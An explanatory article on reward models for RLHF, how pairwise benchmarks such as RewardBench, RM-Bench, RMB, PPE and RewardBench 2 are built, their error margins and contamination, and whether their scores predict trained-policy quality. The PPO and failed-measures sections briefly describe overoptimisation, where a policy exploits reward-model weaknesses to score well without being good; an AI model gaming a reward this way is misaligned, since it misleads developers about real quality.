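# Do pairwise benchmarks predict how well a reward model trains a language model?

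## What is a reward model, and why is it tested on pairs of responses?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how good people would find the response. Developers of chat assistants use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a language model on human judgements of its answers. Training produces far more responses than people could read, so the reward model scores them instead. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the "policy".

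Anyone who runs RLHF has to choose from well over a hundred reward models. Developers usually compare them with a quick test that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses to a prompt above the worse one. The test takes little compute, but only experiments can show whether reward models that do well on it also train good policies.

### From preferences to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard recipe, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. First, hired labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Second, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeller ranked four to nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and the team trained a reward model on those pairs. The third step used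 about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The fine-tuned model, called the policy, produced a response to each prompt, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

The preference data are noisy. Labellers in that project agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on some labellers' choices correctly predicted the other labellers' choices 69.6% of the time.

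To get from rankings to numbers, developers borrow a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every item has a hidden strength and that the stronger item wins a comparison more often, though not always. For a prompt x and two responses with scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), the probability that people prefer the first is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

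Suppose two responses score 2.0 and 1.0. The gap is 1.0, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that people would pick the first response about 73 times in 100. A gap of 2.0 gives about 0.88, and a gap of zero gives 0.5.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights until these predictions match the labels as well as possible. For each pair, with one response the labeller chose and one the labeller rejected, the loss is

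loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ).

If the labeller chose the response with score 2.0, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeller chose the other response, the loss is about 1.31, and training lowers the 2.0 score and raises the other one.

These formulas use only the gap between the two scores. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues had to set a zero point by shifting the scores so that the labellers' own answers averaged zero.

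The size of the gap does affect the loss, however. If people prefer one response to another 73% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the gap is about 1.0. A reward model that scores the two responses ten points apart is overconfident, so its average loss is higher.

### Three ways to use the score

A trained reward model has several uses, and the responses it has to score differ between them. Researchers have compared benchmark results with performance in three of these uses.

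The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling. A fixed model generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The reward model only has to score ordinary output from one unchanging model, so best-of-N also takes little compute to study. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) generated 16 responses per prompt and had 113 reward models choose among the same responses.

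Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, and it works in a loop:

1. The policy produces responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores them.
3. A further network, the value function, supplies an estimate of the score to be expected. PPO makes a response more likely if it beat the estimate and less likely if it fell short.
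4. A cap on the size of each update keeps the policy from lurching, and the loop starts again with fresh responses from the changed policy.

A policy that chases the score for long enough can end up with responses that score well and are no good, which is known as overoptimisation. PPO therefore usually comes with a penalty for straying from the starting model. Leaving out an optional term that Ouyang and colleagues added to preserve GPT-3's other skills, the quantity to maximise, on average over the policy's responses, is

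r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to response y, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Malik and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their PPO runs, so a response whose log-probability has risen by 20 since the start of training loses one point of reward.

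Two methods related to PPO don't use a value function. Both draw several responses to the same prompt and compare their scores. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average score of the other responses from each response's score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the average score of the whole group, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

All three algorithms use the reward model to score on-policy responses, which come from the policy being trained and change as training goes on. Benchmarks mostly contain off-policy responses, which come from other models or from people. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy on such a benchmark may be misleading when the two kinds of response differ a lot.

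Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model while it runs. It trains the policy on a fixed set of chosen and rejected responses, with the loss

−log σ( β · log( π(chosen|x) / π₀(chosen|x) ) − β · log( π(rejected|x) / π₀(rejected|x) ) ).

The DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with the score replaced by β times the policy's own change in log-probability. A reward model can still be used before training to decide which response in each pair counts as chosen. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) took 8,000 prompts and drew 16 responses to each from the model they meant to train, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored all 128,000 responses. Its top-scoring response to a prompt became the chosen one, and a response at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The reward model therefore scores only the starting model's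 responses, not those the policy produces as DPO changes it.

### Pairwise accuracy

The usual measure of a reward model is its pairwise accuracy. Given n labelled pairs, it is

accuracy = (number of pairs with r(x, chosen) > r(x, rejected)) / n.

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of this kind, which scores reward models by this count. Random guessing gets 50%. Razin and colleagues give a more general definition that replaces the labels with a true reward. They define accuracy as the probability that the reward model and the true reward rank the two responses in the same order, for a pair drawn from some distribution. A reward model's accuracy is therefore always relative to a particular distribution of prompts and pairs.

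Testing on pairs makes sense because human preference data mostly arrive as comparisons, so the labels already exist. A Bradley-Terry score also has no fixed zero, so there is no correct value to check a single score against. Two reward models can be equally good even if one scores everything between 0 and 1 and the other between −20 and 20. Pairs also suit generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgement before giving a score or a verdict. It is easy to ask one of these models which of two responses is better, but it cannot easily compare 32 at once, which is partly why Frick and colleagues added a pairwise task to their benchmark.

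The price is that accuracy depends on the order of the scores and on nothing else. Take four responses to one prompt, A to D, from best to worst, and three invented reward models:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| B | 3.00 | 1.02 | 4.00 |
| C | 2.00 | 1.01 | 2.00 |
| D (worst) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pairs in the right order | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

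Models 1 and 2 both have an accuracy of 100%, but under the Bradley-Terry formula, Model 1 predicts that people prefer B to D 88% of the time, while Model 2 predicts 50.5%. No change of units would turn one set of scores into the other.

For some uses this makes no difference. Best-of-4 returns A under both models. If both label data for DPO by rank, as in the experiment by Frick and colleagues, they produce identical training pairs. But it matters in reinforcement learning, where the update uses the scores themselves. Under RLOO, Model 1 gives B a score of 3.00 against an average of 2.33 for the other three responses, so training makes B more likely. Model 2 gives B 1.02 against an average of 2.00, so training makes B less likely, even though both models rank the responses in the same order and have perfect accuracy.

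### Why developers want a cheap test

A reward model's accuracy matters only as a means to training a good language model. For Frick and colleagues, the "ultimate test" of a reward model is whether it leads to a good language model after RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the same distinction. It describes accuracy as the more direct measure of how well a system has learned preferences, but the aim as a good policy, which often does not require a perfectly accurate reward model.

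The most direct way to compare reward models is to train a policy with each one and see which policy comes out best, but this takes a lot of compute. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) compares a new kind of reward model with several existing ones. Each PPO run used 32 Nvidia H800 chips for about 48 hours, or roughly 1,500 chip-hours for one reward model and one policy. With a larger policy of 32 billion parameters, a run used 64 chips for about 72 hours, or roughly 4,600 chip-hours. Testing twenty reward models with the smaller policy would take about 30,000 chip-hours, even with only one learning rate for each.

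Someone then has to judge the results. Frick and colleagues put their trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers, and collected 12,190 votes over six days. Because of the cost, they tested only nine reward models. Malik and colleagues ran best-of-N with 113 reward models but PPO with only 17.

A benchmark avoids nearly all of this. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts with two responses each, so testing a reward model on it means scoring 5,970 responses, with no training.

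Running a benchmark takes less compute than training a policy, so developers need to know whether they can use benchmark scores to predict which reward models will train better policies. To test this, researchers record the benchmark scores of several reward models, then train the same starting policy with each one, keeping the prompts and the algorithm the same. They measure the quality of each resulting policy, called downstream performance, using human votes, standard tasks, or a "gold" reward that the experiment treats as the truth. They then calculate a correlation coefficient, which measures how closely benchmark scores and downstream performance move together.

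Three correlation coefficients are in common use. All run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship of the kind the coefficient measures. Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it depends only on how similarly the two columns order the reward models. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs of reward models that both columns put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is closely related to pairwise accuracy. Model 3 above gets five of its six pairs right, so its Kendall correlation with the true order is 5/6 − 1/6, or 0.67.

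In such a study, each reward model counts as one data point no matter how many response pairs the benchmark contains, so the experiment with nine reward models has only nine data points.

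## How are the benchmarks built, and what does a score mean?

Every item in a reward model benchmark has a prompt, two or more responses and a label for the best one. Benchmark designers get these in very different ways, and their choices strongly affect the score. One well-known reward model gets 94% on one benchmark and 64% on another.

### Where the items come from

Lambert and colleagues assembled most of RewardBench from existing tests. Its 2,985 pairs fall into four areas. In Chat (358 pairs), the better response usually comes from a much stronger model, such as GPT-4 Turbo against Alpaca 7B, a small early chat model. Chat Hard (456 pairs) consists mostly of trick items, and in many of them the worse response is well written but answers a slightly different prompt. In Safety (740 pairs), the better response is usually a refusal, but for 250 prompts that only sound dangerous, it is an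 answer. Reasoning (1,431 pairs) pairs working programs with buggy ones and correct maths solutions with incorrect ones.

The overall score is an average of the area scores, so a Chat pair counts about four times as much as a typical Reasoning pair. The original formula also included some older preference test sets at half weight, but later papers leave them out. Leaving them out is enough on its own to raise the score of a reward model called ArmoRM from 89.0 to 90.8.

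Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, objected to pairing a strong model's response with a weak model's, because a reward model can do well on such pairs by responding to the strong model's style, without detecting any mistakes. For most of their 1,327 prompts, they therefore took both responses from GPT-4o. For chat, they had GPT-4o add factual errors to its own answers. For maths and code, they sampled several answers and kept a right one and a wrong one.

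One example is about Schrödinger's cat. The right answer says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer is identical except that it says "entanglement" instead of "superposition". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, so it passed. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the end of the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, so the reward model failed.

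RM-Bench includes every response in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting. Each of the three right versions is paired with each of the three wrong ones, which makes nine comparisons per prompt. In "easy" comparisons the right answer has the fancier style, in "normal" ones both answers have the same style, and in "hard" ones the wrong answer has the fancier style.

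To get more realistic prompts for *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) took about 3,200, mainly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They had 14 language models answer the prompts, and GPT-4 scored the answers on a five-point scale. The team then made over 18,000 pairs of answers with different scores, leaving out pairs whose scores differed by 2.5 or more because those would be too easy. They also made lists in which a reward model has to score one winning answer above all the losing ones.

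The benchmark by Frick and colleagues, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 Chatbot Arena users on responses from 20 language models. The second uses 2,555 prompts from five standard tests of knowledge, maths, science, coding and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 responses from a single model, and a program checks which are correct. The team dropped nearly all prompts that the model got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. Each remaining prompt also supplies five pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response.

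RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unpublished questions from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have been trained on them. Each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, except in the Ties category.

| Area | Items | What makes a response wrong | How the team settled the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | A factual error | Two language models had to agree |
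| Precise instruction following | 160 | It breaks a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program checked the rule |
| Math | 183 | A wrong answer | Majority vote among model answers, then a check by hand |
| Safety | 450 | It complies where it should refuse | GPT-4o applied written criteria, then people checked |
| Focus | 495 | It answers an altered version of the prompt | The construction method fixes the label |
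| Ties | 102 | A wrong answer to a question with many right ones | A check by hand |

Ties is the only area of RewardBench 2 in which the size of the gaps between scores counts as well as their order. A typical prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. Part of the result depends on whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and the rest on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 1.5 and "grey" 1.0. Both right answers score higher than the wrong one, but the gap between green and grey is 0.5 and the spread between red and green is 1.5, so the reward model fails the second test.

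The programme of ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, lists *RewardBench 2* under the title *RewardEval*, so RewardEval isn't a sixth benchmark. The two abstracts are identical apart from the benchmark's name, and a bibliography of the conference lists the paper by Malik and colleagues as *RewardBench 2*.

### Votes, checkable answers and planted errors

Human votes measure what people like, which includes some things that have little to do with quality. Frick and colleagues tested a rule that always picks the longer response. It matched 59.8% of the votes, but on the pairs with checkable answers it was right 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which led RewardBench in October 2024, matched 56.6% of the votes, fewer than the length rule.

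Checkable answers avoid this problem, because when a program checks code by running it, the code's length doesn't affect the result. But they cover only questions with a definite answer, and they rest on the assumption, which Frick and colleagues state openly, that expert humans would always prefer a correct response to an incorrect one. A reward model could get every such pair right and still be poor at judging writing that has no definite answer, such as a condolence letter.

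A score also depends on where the wrong responses come from. For the Factuality area, Malik and colleagues compared natural mistakes, which language models made on their own, with planted ones, which the models were told to make. Reward models detected the natural mistakes less reliably. A benchmark full of planted mistakes will therefore tend to overstate how well a reward model would do in training, where the policy makes its own mistakes. Using only natural mistakes would have left too few items, so the team used both, and slightly more than half of the Factuality items have planted mistakes.

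A generative reward model's score also depends on how its instructions are worded. On PPE's correctness pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 68% with one standard judging prompt and 59% with another. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tried two ways of prompting each generative model and reported the better result.

### Why 90% on pairs becomes 73% on fours

Random guessing scores 50% with two responses and 25% with four, so scores on the two formats aren't comparable. The four-response format leaves more room between a guess and a perfect score.

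To pick the right response out of four, a reward model has to score it above each of three wrong ones. If it gets 90% of pairs right and its mistakes are independent, the chance of winning all three comparisons is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%.

The same reward model would therefore score 90% on pairs and 73% on sets of four. Correcting for guessing doesn't close the gap, because 90% is 80% of the way from chance to a perfect score on pairs, while 73% is only 64% of the way on sets of four.

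The formula tends to exaggerate the drop from pairs to sets of four responses, because real mistakes aren't independent. All three comparisons in a set involve the same right response, so a high score for that response helps it win all three. For example, a reward model that gives random scores gets half of all pairs right, so the formula predicts 12.5% on sets of four, but the model actually gets 25%.

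Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4o's accuracy on RMB dropped from 81.5% on helpfulness pairs to 63.9% on helpfulness lists. Every list has at least two losers. If GPT-4o's mistakes were independent, it would be right on 66% of lists with two losers and 54% of lists with three.

The format also explains some of the drop in scores from RewardBench to RewardBench 2. A later version of the Skywork model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, scores 94.3% on the first and 75.3% on the second. Cubing 0.943 gives 84%, so the change of format could explain at most about ten of the 19 points. The rest must come from harder items and the different mix of areas.

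### How high can a score go?

People disagree about which response is better, so no reward model can match every vote. To see what this does to scores, suppose that a fraction e of the labels are wrong at random and that a reward model is truly right with probability q. Its expected score is

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e.

If 20% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a perfect reward model scores 80%, one that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 68%. Noisy labels therefore lower the best possible score and shrink the gaps between reward models, so a true gap of ten points becomes six.

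Disagreement between voters seems to limit scores on PPE's human votes. The best result Frick and colleagues report is 68.6%, from several language models judging together. The best single reward model scored 66.6%, and the length rule scored 59.8%, only nine points below the top result. On maths prompts, where there is less room for taste, the group of language models reached 73.6%. Lambert and colleagues give similar limits of 60% to 70% for older preference test sets and attribute them to disagreement between annotators.

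A reward model's maximum score can be higher than the rate at which people agree with each other. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B. Two people chosen at random both pick A 64% of the time and both pick B 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. A reward model that always picks A matches a randomly chosen person 80% of the time.

More generally, if two raters agree at a rate a, the ceiling lies somewhere between

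a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

If two raters agree 73% of the time, for example, the ceiling is between 73% and 84%. It is 73% if people are unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 84% if they disagree equally often about every pair. Nobody can calculate this range for PPE, because each pair of responses has only one vote.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) later exceeded 69% on PPE. It trained eight reward models on up to 40 million preference pairs from public sources, and the best of them matched 79.8% of PPE's votes. The size of the jump is puzzling. Two of its 8-billion-parameter models, trained on the same 26 million pairs, scored 77.3% and 70.6%. They differ mainly in the language model they started from, Llama 3.1 for the first and Qwen3 for the second. Such a high score could come from better prediction of the crowd's taste or from overlap between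 the test data and something the model saw in training, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

### Which gaps are too small to matter?

A benchmark is a sample of the items its designers could have written, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. For an accuracy p on n items, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

The instruction-following area of RewardBench 2 has 160 items, so an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 4.0 percentage points and a 95% margin of about ±8 points. The best two scores that Malik and colleagues published are 66.3% and 61.9%, or 106 and 99 correct items. A difference of seven items doesn't establish that one reward model judges instruction following better than the other. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, with 41.9%, is clearly behind both.

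The benchmark's overall score is a plain average of six areas of unequal size, so its variance is the sum of the six areas' variances divided by 36. For the top model in those results, which scored 84.1%, this gives a standard error of 1.1 points and a margin of about ±2.1. The figure is approximate because the Ties score isn't a simple proportion. The three smallest areas contain 24% of the items but contribute about 91% of the variance.

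When two reward models are compared, each score has its own error. If these errors were independent, the margin of error on the difference between the scores would be about 3 points. It is usually smaller, because both models are tested on the same items and tend to get the same ones wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to about 2 points. Anyone with the item-by-item results can calculate it exactly.

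A gap of 3 points or more on RewardBench 2 is probably real, and a gap of 1 point usually means very little. The first-place model (84.1%) is clearly ahead of the fourth (80.0%), but its lead over the second (82.1%) is uncertain. The models in eighth to fifteenth place all score between 75.3% and 76.7%, and their order could easily change with a new set of questions.

More comparisons don't always make a score more precise. RM-Bench has nearly 12,000 comparisons, but they come from 1,327 prompts. A reward model that misses an error in one style will often miss the same error in another, so the score's precision is closer to what 1,327 comparisons would give.

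All these margins of error account only for the choice of items, not for wrong labels or differences between the benchmark's prompts and the ones a developer cares about.

### Saturation

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which created both versions of RewardBench, opened the *RewardBench* leaderboard in March 2024 with Starling-RM-34B in first place. Its scores in the four areas averaged 82.7%. The leader had 93.8% by October 2024, and a Skywork-Reward-V2 model reached 97.8% in July 2025, which leaves later models at most 2.2 points to gain.

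A score as high as 97.8% is partly a sign that the reward model has learned the benchmark's labelling habits. Zhou and colleagues had three people judge a sample of RewardBench pairs, and on the helpfulness items the three agreed with the official label only 74.8% of the time. Some of the disagreement must be human error, because people miss bugs in code. But the reward model agrees with the labels far more often than people do, so the last few points of its score may have little to do with human preference.

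Progress on RewardBench also stopped carrying over to other tests. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that going from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench brought no consistent improvement on newer benchmarks. Of the 20 top models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. Their results for four models show how much the benchmarks can disagree:

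| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE votes | PPE correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 64.9 | 73.1 | 73.8 | 67.7 | 67.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 63.6 | 61.9 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.5 | 64.2 | 64.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.8 | 86.5 | 96.0 | 89.3 | 79.8 | 87.2 |

GPT-4o scores well below the Gemma-based Skywork model on both versions of RewardBench and above it on everything else. The Skywork model's RM-Bench score of 67.6% is the average of its scores on easy (88.9%), normal (71.9%) and hard (42.1%) comparisons.

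Malik and colleagues report much closer agreement, with a Pearson correlation of 0.97 between RewardBench and RewardBench 2 scores across 17 reward models they trained themselves. But those models ranged from 6% to 73% on RewardBench 2, and some were deliberately made bad by training them on reversed labels. Almost any two sensible benchmarks would agree over such a wide range. The two benchmarks agreed less well on reward models from other developers, which the team sees as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the first RewardBench.

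### Training data that overlapped with the test

The best-documented case of overlap involves the first Skywork models. While Liu, Zeng and colleagues were writing *Skywork-Reward* (2024), the RewardBench team warned them that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. Most of the suspect prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset generated by Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. The team suspected that this Llama model had been trained on the benchmark's prompts and then reproduced them.

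A script that looks for shared runs of about seven words or more found matches for 673 RewardBench prompts, or 23% of the benchmark. Other popular training sets also overlapped with RewardBench. Preference 700K, which many open reward models use, matched 800 prompts.

Liu and colleagues removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs and retrained their models. The scores should have fallen if the overlap had inflated them, but they rose from 92.5% to 93.1% for the smaller model and from 93.8% to 94.3% for the larger. Both changes are within RewardBench's sampling error of about one point either way, so they don't show that cleaning the data helped. They do suggest that this overlap had not added several points to the scores. The overlap was in the prompts, and seeing a prompt in training is less useful than seeing the test responses with their labels.

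The cleaned training set still matched 460 RewardBench prompts. Removing all of these matches barely changed the scores. The code for Ai2's *reward-bench* leaderboard now includes a list of contaminated models, which its maintainers have extended.

### The leaders in 2026

In 2026, Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects published results, still listed Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M first on RewardBench, RM-Bench, RMB and PPE's human votes, with the same scores as in the table above. No listed model had beaten it on any of the four since July 2025.

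Scores on RewardBench 2 have more room to rise. A Stanford database has results for 188 models on it and lists it as not saturated. The best score on Wizwand is 92.1%, against 86.5% for the Skywork model. That gap is well outside the sampling error, but the 92.1% is weaker evidence than a published result because the top model is unnamed and Wizwand isn't the official leaderboard.

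## Do reward models with higher scores produce better trained models?

A reward model with a very low benchmark score usually prefers the worse response, so training a policy with it will make the policy worse. Benchmark scores also predict fairly well how a reward model will do in best-of-N sampling. They are much less useful for choosing between two decent reward models for reinforcement learning. In one PPO experiment, the reward models with the highest scores trained some of the worst policies.

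Most of the evidence comes from two experiments. Frick and colleagues trained policies with nine reward models and had people judge the results. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models for best-of-N sampling and 17 for PPO, and scored the results on standard tests.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues picked popular, general-purpose reward models that did well on RewardBench, because they expected these to be the hardest to tell apart. Each reward model labelled the DPO training data for its own copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Of the 8,000 prompts, 7,000 came from Chatbot Arena users and the rest from two tests of knowledge and maths. For each prompt, they chose a rank at random and used the response that each reward model placed at that rank as the rejected one, so the trained copies differed only in which reward model had labelled their data.

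The blind vote on Chatbot Arena in September 2024 included three unmodified Llama models for comparison. Each model appeared in about 2,000 votes, which the team turned into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE votes (%) | Accuracy on PPE correctness pairs (%) | Ranking of 20 chat models (Spearman) | Arena score of the trained policy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
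| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 69 | 0.93 | 1216 (1206 to 1226) |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 62 | 0.91 | 1209 (1199 to 1219) |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 60 | 0.76 | 1204 (1194 to 1212) |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 64 | 0.69 | 1200 (1191 to 1209) |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 60.6 | 61 | 0.89 | 1189 (1181 to 1198) |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 61 | 0.88 | 1176 (1166 to 1185) |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 56 | 0.95 | 1173 (1163 to 1182) |
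| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 63 | 0.76 | 1173 (1163 to 1182) |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 61 | 0.86 | 1172 (1163 to 1180) |

The starting model scored 1178, with an interval from 1168 to 1187. Training with four of the nine reward models clearly raised that score, training with ArmoRM may have raised it, and training with the other four left it about the same. The top and bottom policies differ by only 44 points. Arena scores use the same scale as chess ratings, so people would prefer the top policy to the bottom one about 56% of the time.

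Accuracy on human votes predicted the Arena scores better than any other measure the team tried, with a reported Pearson correlation of 0.77. The correlation is 0.71 when this reference calculates it from the plain accuracies in the table, so the reported figure presumably comes from a narrower category of prompts or another way of combining the categories. The correlation for accuracy on the correctness pairs is about 0.60.

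### How much can nine data points show?

The usual way to put an interval around a correlation r from n data points is to convert it to

z = ½ ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) ),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.77, z is 1.02, and with nine reward models the standard error is 0.41. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.22 to 1.82. Converted back, the interval for the correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The true relationship could be almost perfect, or too weak to help anyone choose a reward model. More votes would hardly narrow this range, because the Arena scores are already fairly precise. Only more reward models would.

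Even this interval is too optimistic, because it assumes that the team chose one measure in advance. They compared at least 74 combinations of metric and prompt category. With nine data points, a correlation has to exceed 0.67 to reach the usual 5% significance level, and 74 unrelated measures would produce about two positive correlations of that size by luck. The real measures overlap heavily, so the number of chance correlations among them is hard to estimate. Accuracy is the measure most people would have picked beforehand, though, which counts in the result's favour.

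The correlation between accuracy and Arena score also depends heavily on the two Athene models, which rank first and second on both measures. Without them, the correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.28. Several of the people who built PPE also built Athene, so these two data points aren't fully independent of the benchmark.

The benchmark had another advantage as a predictor because its votes and most of the DPO prompts came from the same pool of 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes, and Chatbot Arena visitors then judged the policies. It will probably predict less well for developers whose users ask for other things. To check whether a shared taste for long, heavily formatted answers explained the result, the team adjusted the Arena scores for length and formatting. The correlations with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, and those with accuracy on the correctness pairs didn't change.

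### Which measures failed?

PPE also tests whether a reward model can rank whole chat models. The reward model scores responses from 20 chat models, and a Spearman correlation compares the resulting ranking with the one based on human votes. Reward models' results on this test had almost no correlation with the Arena scores of the policies trained with them.

Of the nine reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B produced the most accurate league table, with a correlation of 0.95. Yet it had the lowest accuracy on individual votes, and the policy trained with it did no better than the starting model. A league table averages over many prompts, so mistakes on single responses cancel out. They don't cancel in the same way during training, because the policy learns from each wrong label separately.

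RewardBench did worse. Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and the Arena scores. But the team had selected reward models that did well on RewardBench, and with only nine models in a narrow range of scores, the correlation could easily be negative by chance. The result is good evidence that small differences near the top of RewardBench didn't matter here, but it does little to show that a higher score does harm.

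A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories seemed to matter more than its average accuracy. The team put each reward model's accuracy in six categories, such as coding, maths and easy prompts, on a common scale. They then summarised each reward model by its typical category, its best, its worst or something in between. Summaries close to the worst category predicted the Arena scores best, with a peak correlation of 0.80.

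They argue that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. That explanation fits PPO better than their experiment, which used DPO, because in DPO the reward model doesn't score new responses from the policy as it trains. A simpler explanation is that a reward model that is weak in one area gives many wrong labels to the training data in that area. In any case, nine models are far too few to establish a rise as small as 0.77 to 0.80.

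### Best-of-16 with 113 reward models

The strongest correlation between a benchmark and later performance comes from best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues took prompts from seven tests covering maths, coding, factual questions, reasoning, instruction following and general chat. They generated the responses with Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that Ai2 fine-tuned to follow instructions. Each reward model's result was the average test score of the responses it picked.

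The Pearson correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and average test results was 0.87. If the reward models were independent, the 95% interval would run from 0.82 to 0.91. They aren't quite independent, since many share a base model or training data, but this is still much stronger evidence than a result from nine models.

Factuality was the area of the benchmark that correlated most strongly with the average result, and Math predicted results in both maths and coding well. Focus and Ties were less informative, and Malik and colleagues say this is because none of the tests directly uses the skills those two areas measure.

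The choice of generator probably helped. The team also tried stronger models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but they answered too many questions correctly. If 15 of 16 responses are correct, even a poor reward model will nearly always pick a correct one, so good and poor reward models get similar results. Benchmark scores therefore probably matter less than 0.87 suggests when developers use best-of-N with a strong model on easy questions.

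The DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues is closer to best-of-16 than to PPO because, as in best-of-16, each reward model selected the responses it scored highest from 16 generated by an unchanged model. It makes sense that accuracy predicted the results of both DPO and best-of-16 to some degree.

### A plateau in PPO

For the PPO runs, Malik and colleagues started from the same Tulu model and trained it with 17 of their own reward models. They scored each resulting policy by its average over nine tests. The starting model scored 54.1, and a version that Ai2 had trained with DPO scored 60.3.

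Nine of the reward models had decent RewardBench 2 scores, from 49.8 to 68.5, and were well matched to the policy. They started from a Tulu model, and their training data included the kind of prompts used in PPO. The policies trained with them scored between 59.5 and 60.7, almost the same as the DPO model. The lowest-scoring reward model produced a policy that scored 60.2, and the highest-scoring one produced a policy that scored 59.8. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score, 55.5.

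Much of the remaining variation is probably noise. Two of the nine reward models have the same base model, training data, learning rate and number of training passes, yet the policies trained with them scored 59.5 and 60.3. That 0.8-point gap is two-thirds of the 1.2-point gap between the best and worst of the nine policies.

The three reward models that the team had trained on reversed labels trace out the bottom of the curve:

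| RewardBench 2 score | PPO result | Change from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | 38.0 | −16.1 |
| 22.1 | 54.2 | +0.1 |
| 41.4 | 56.4 | +2.3 |
| 49.8 to 68.5 (nine models) | 59.5 to 60.7 | +5.4 to +6.6 |

Training with the reward model that scored 6.1%, well below chance, made the policy's answers worse. Training with one that scored close to chance did not improve them. Results improved as benchmark scores rose to around 50, then stopped improving.

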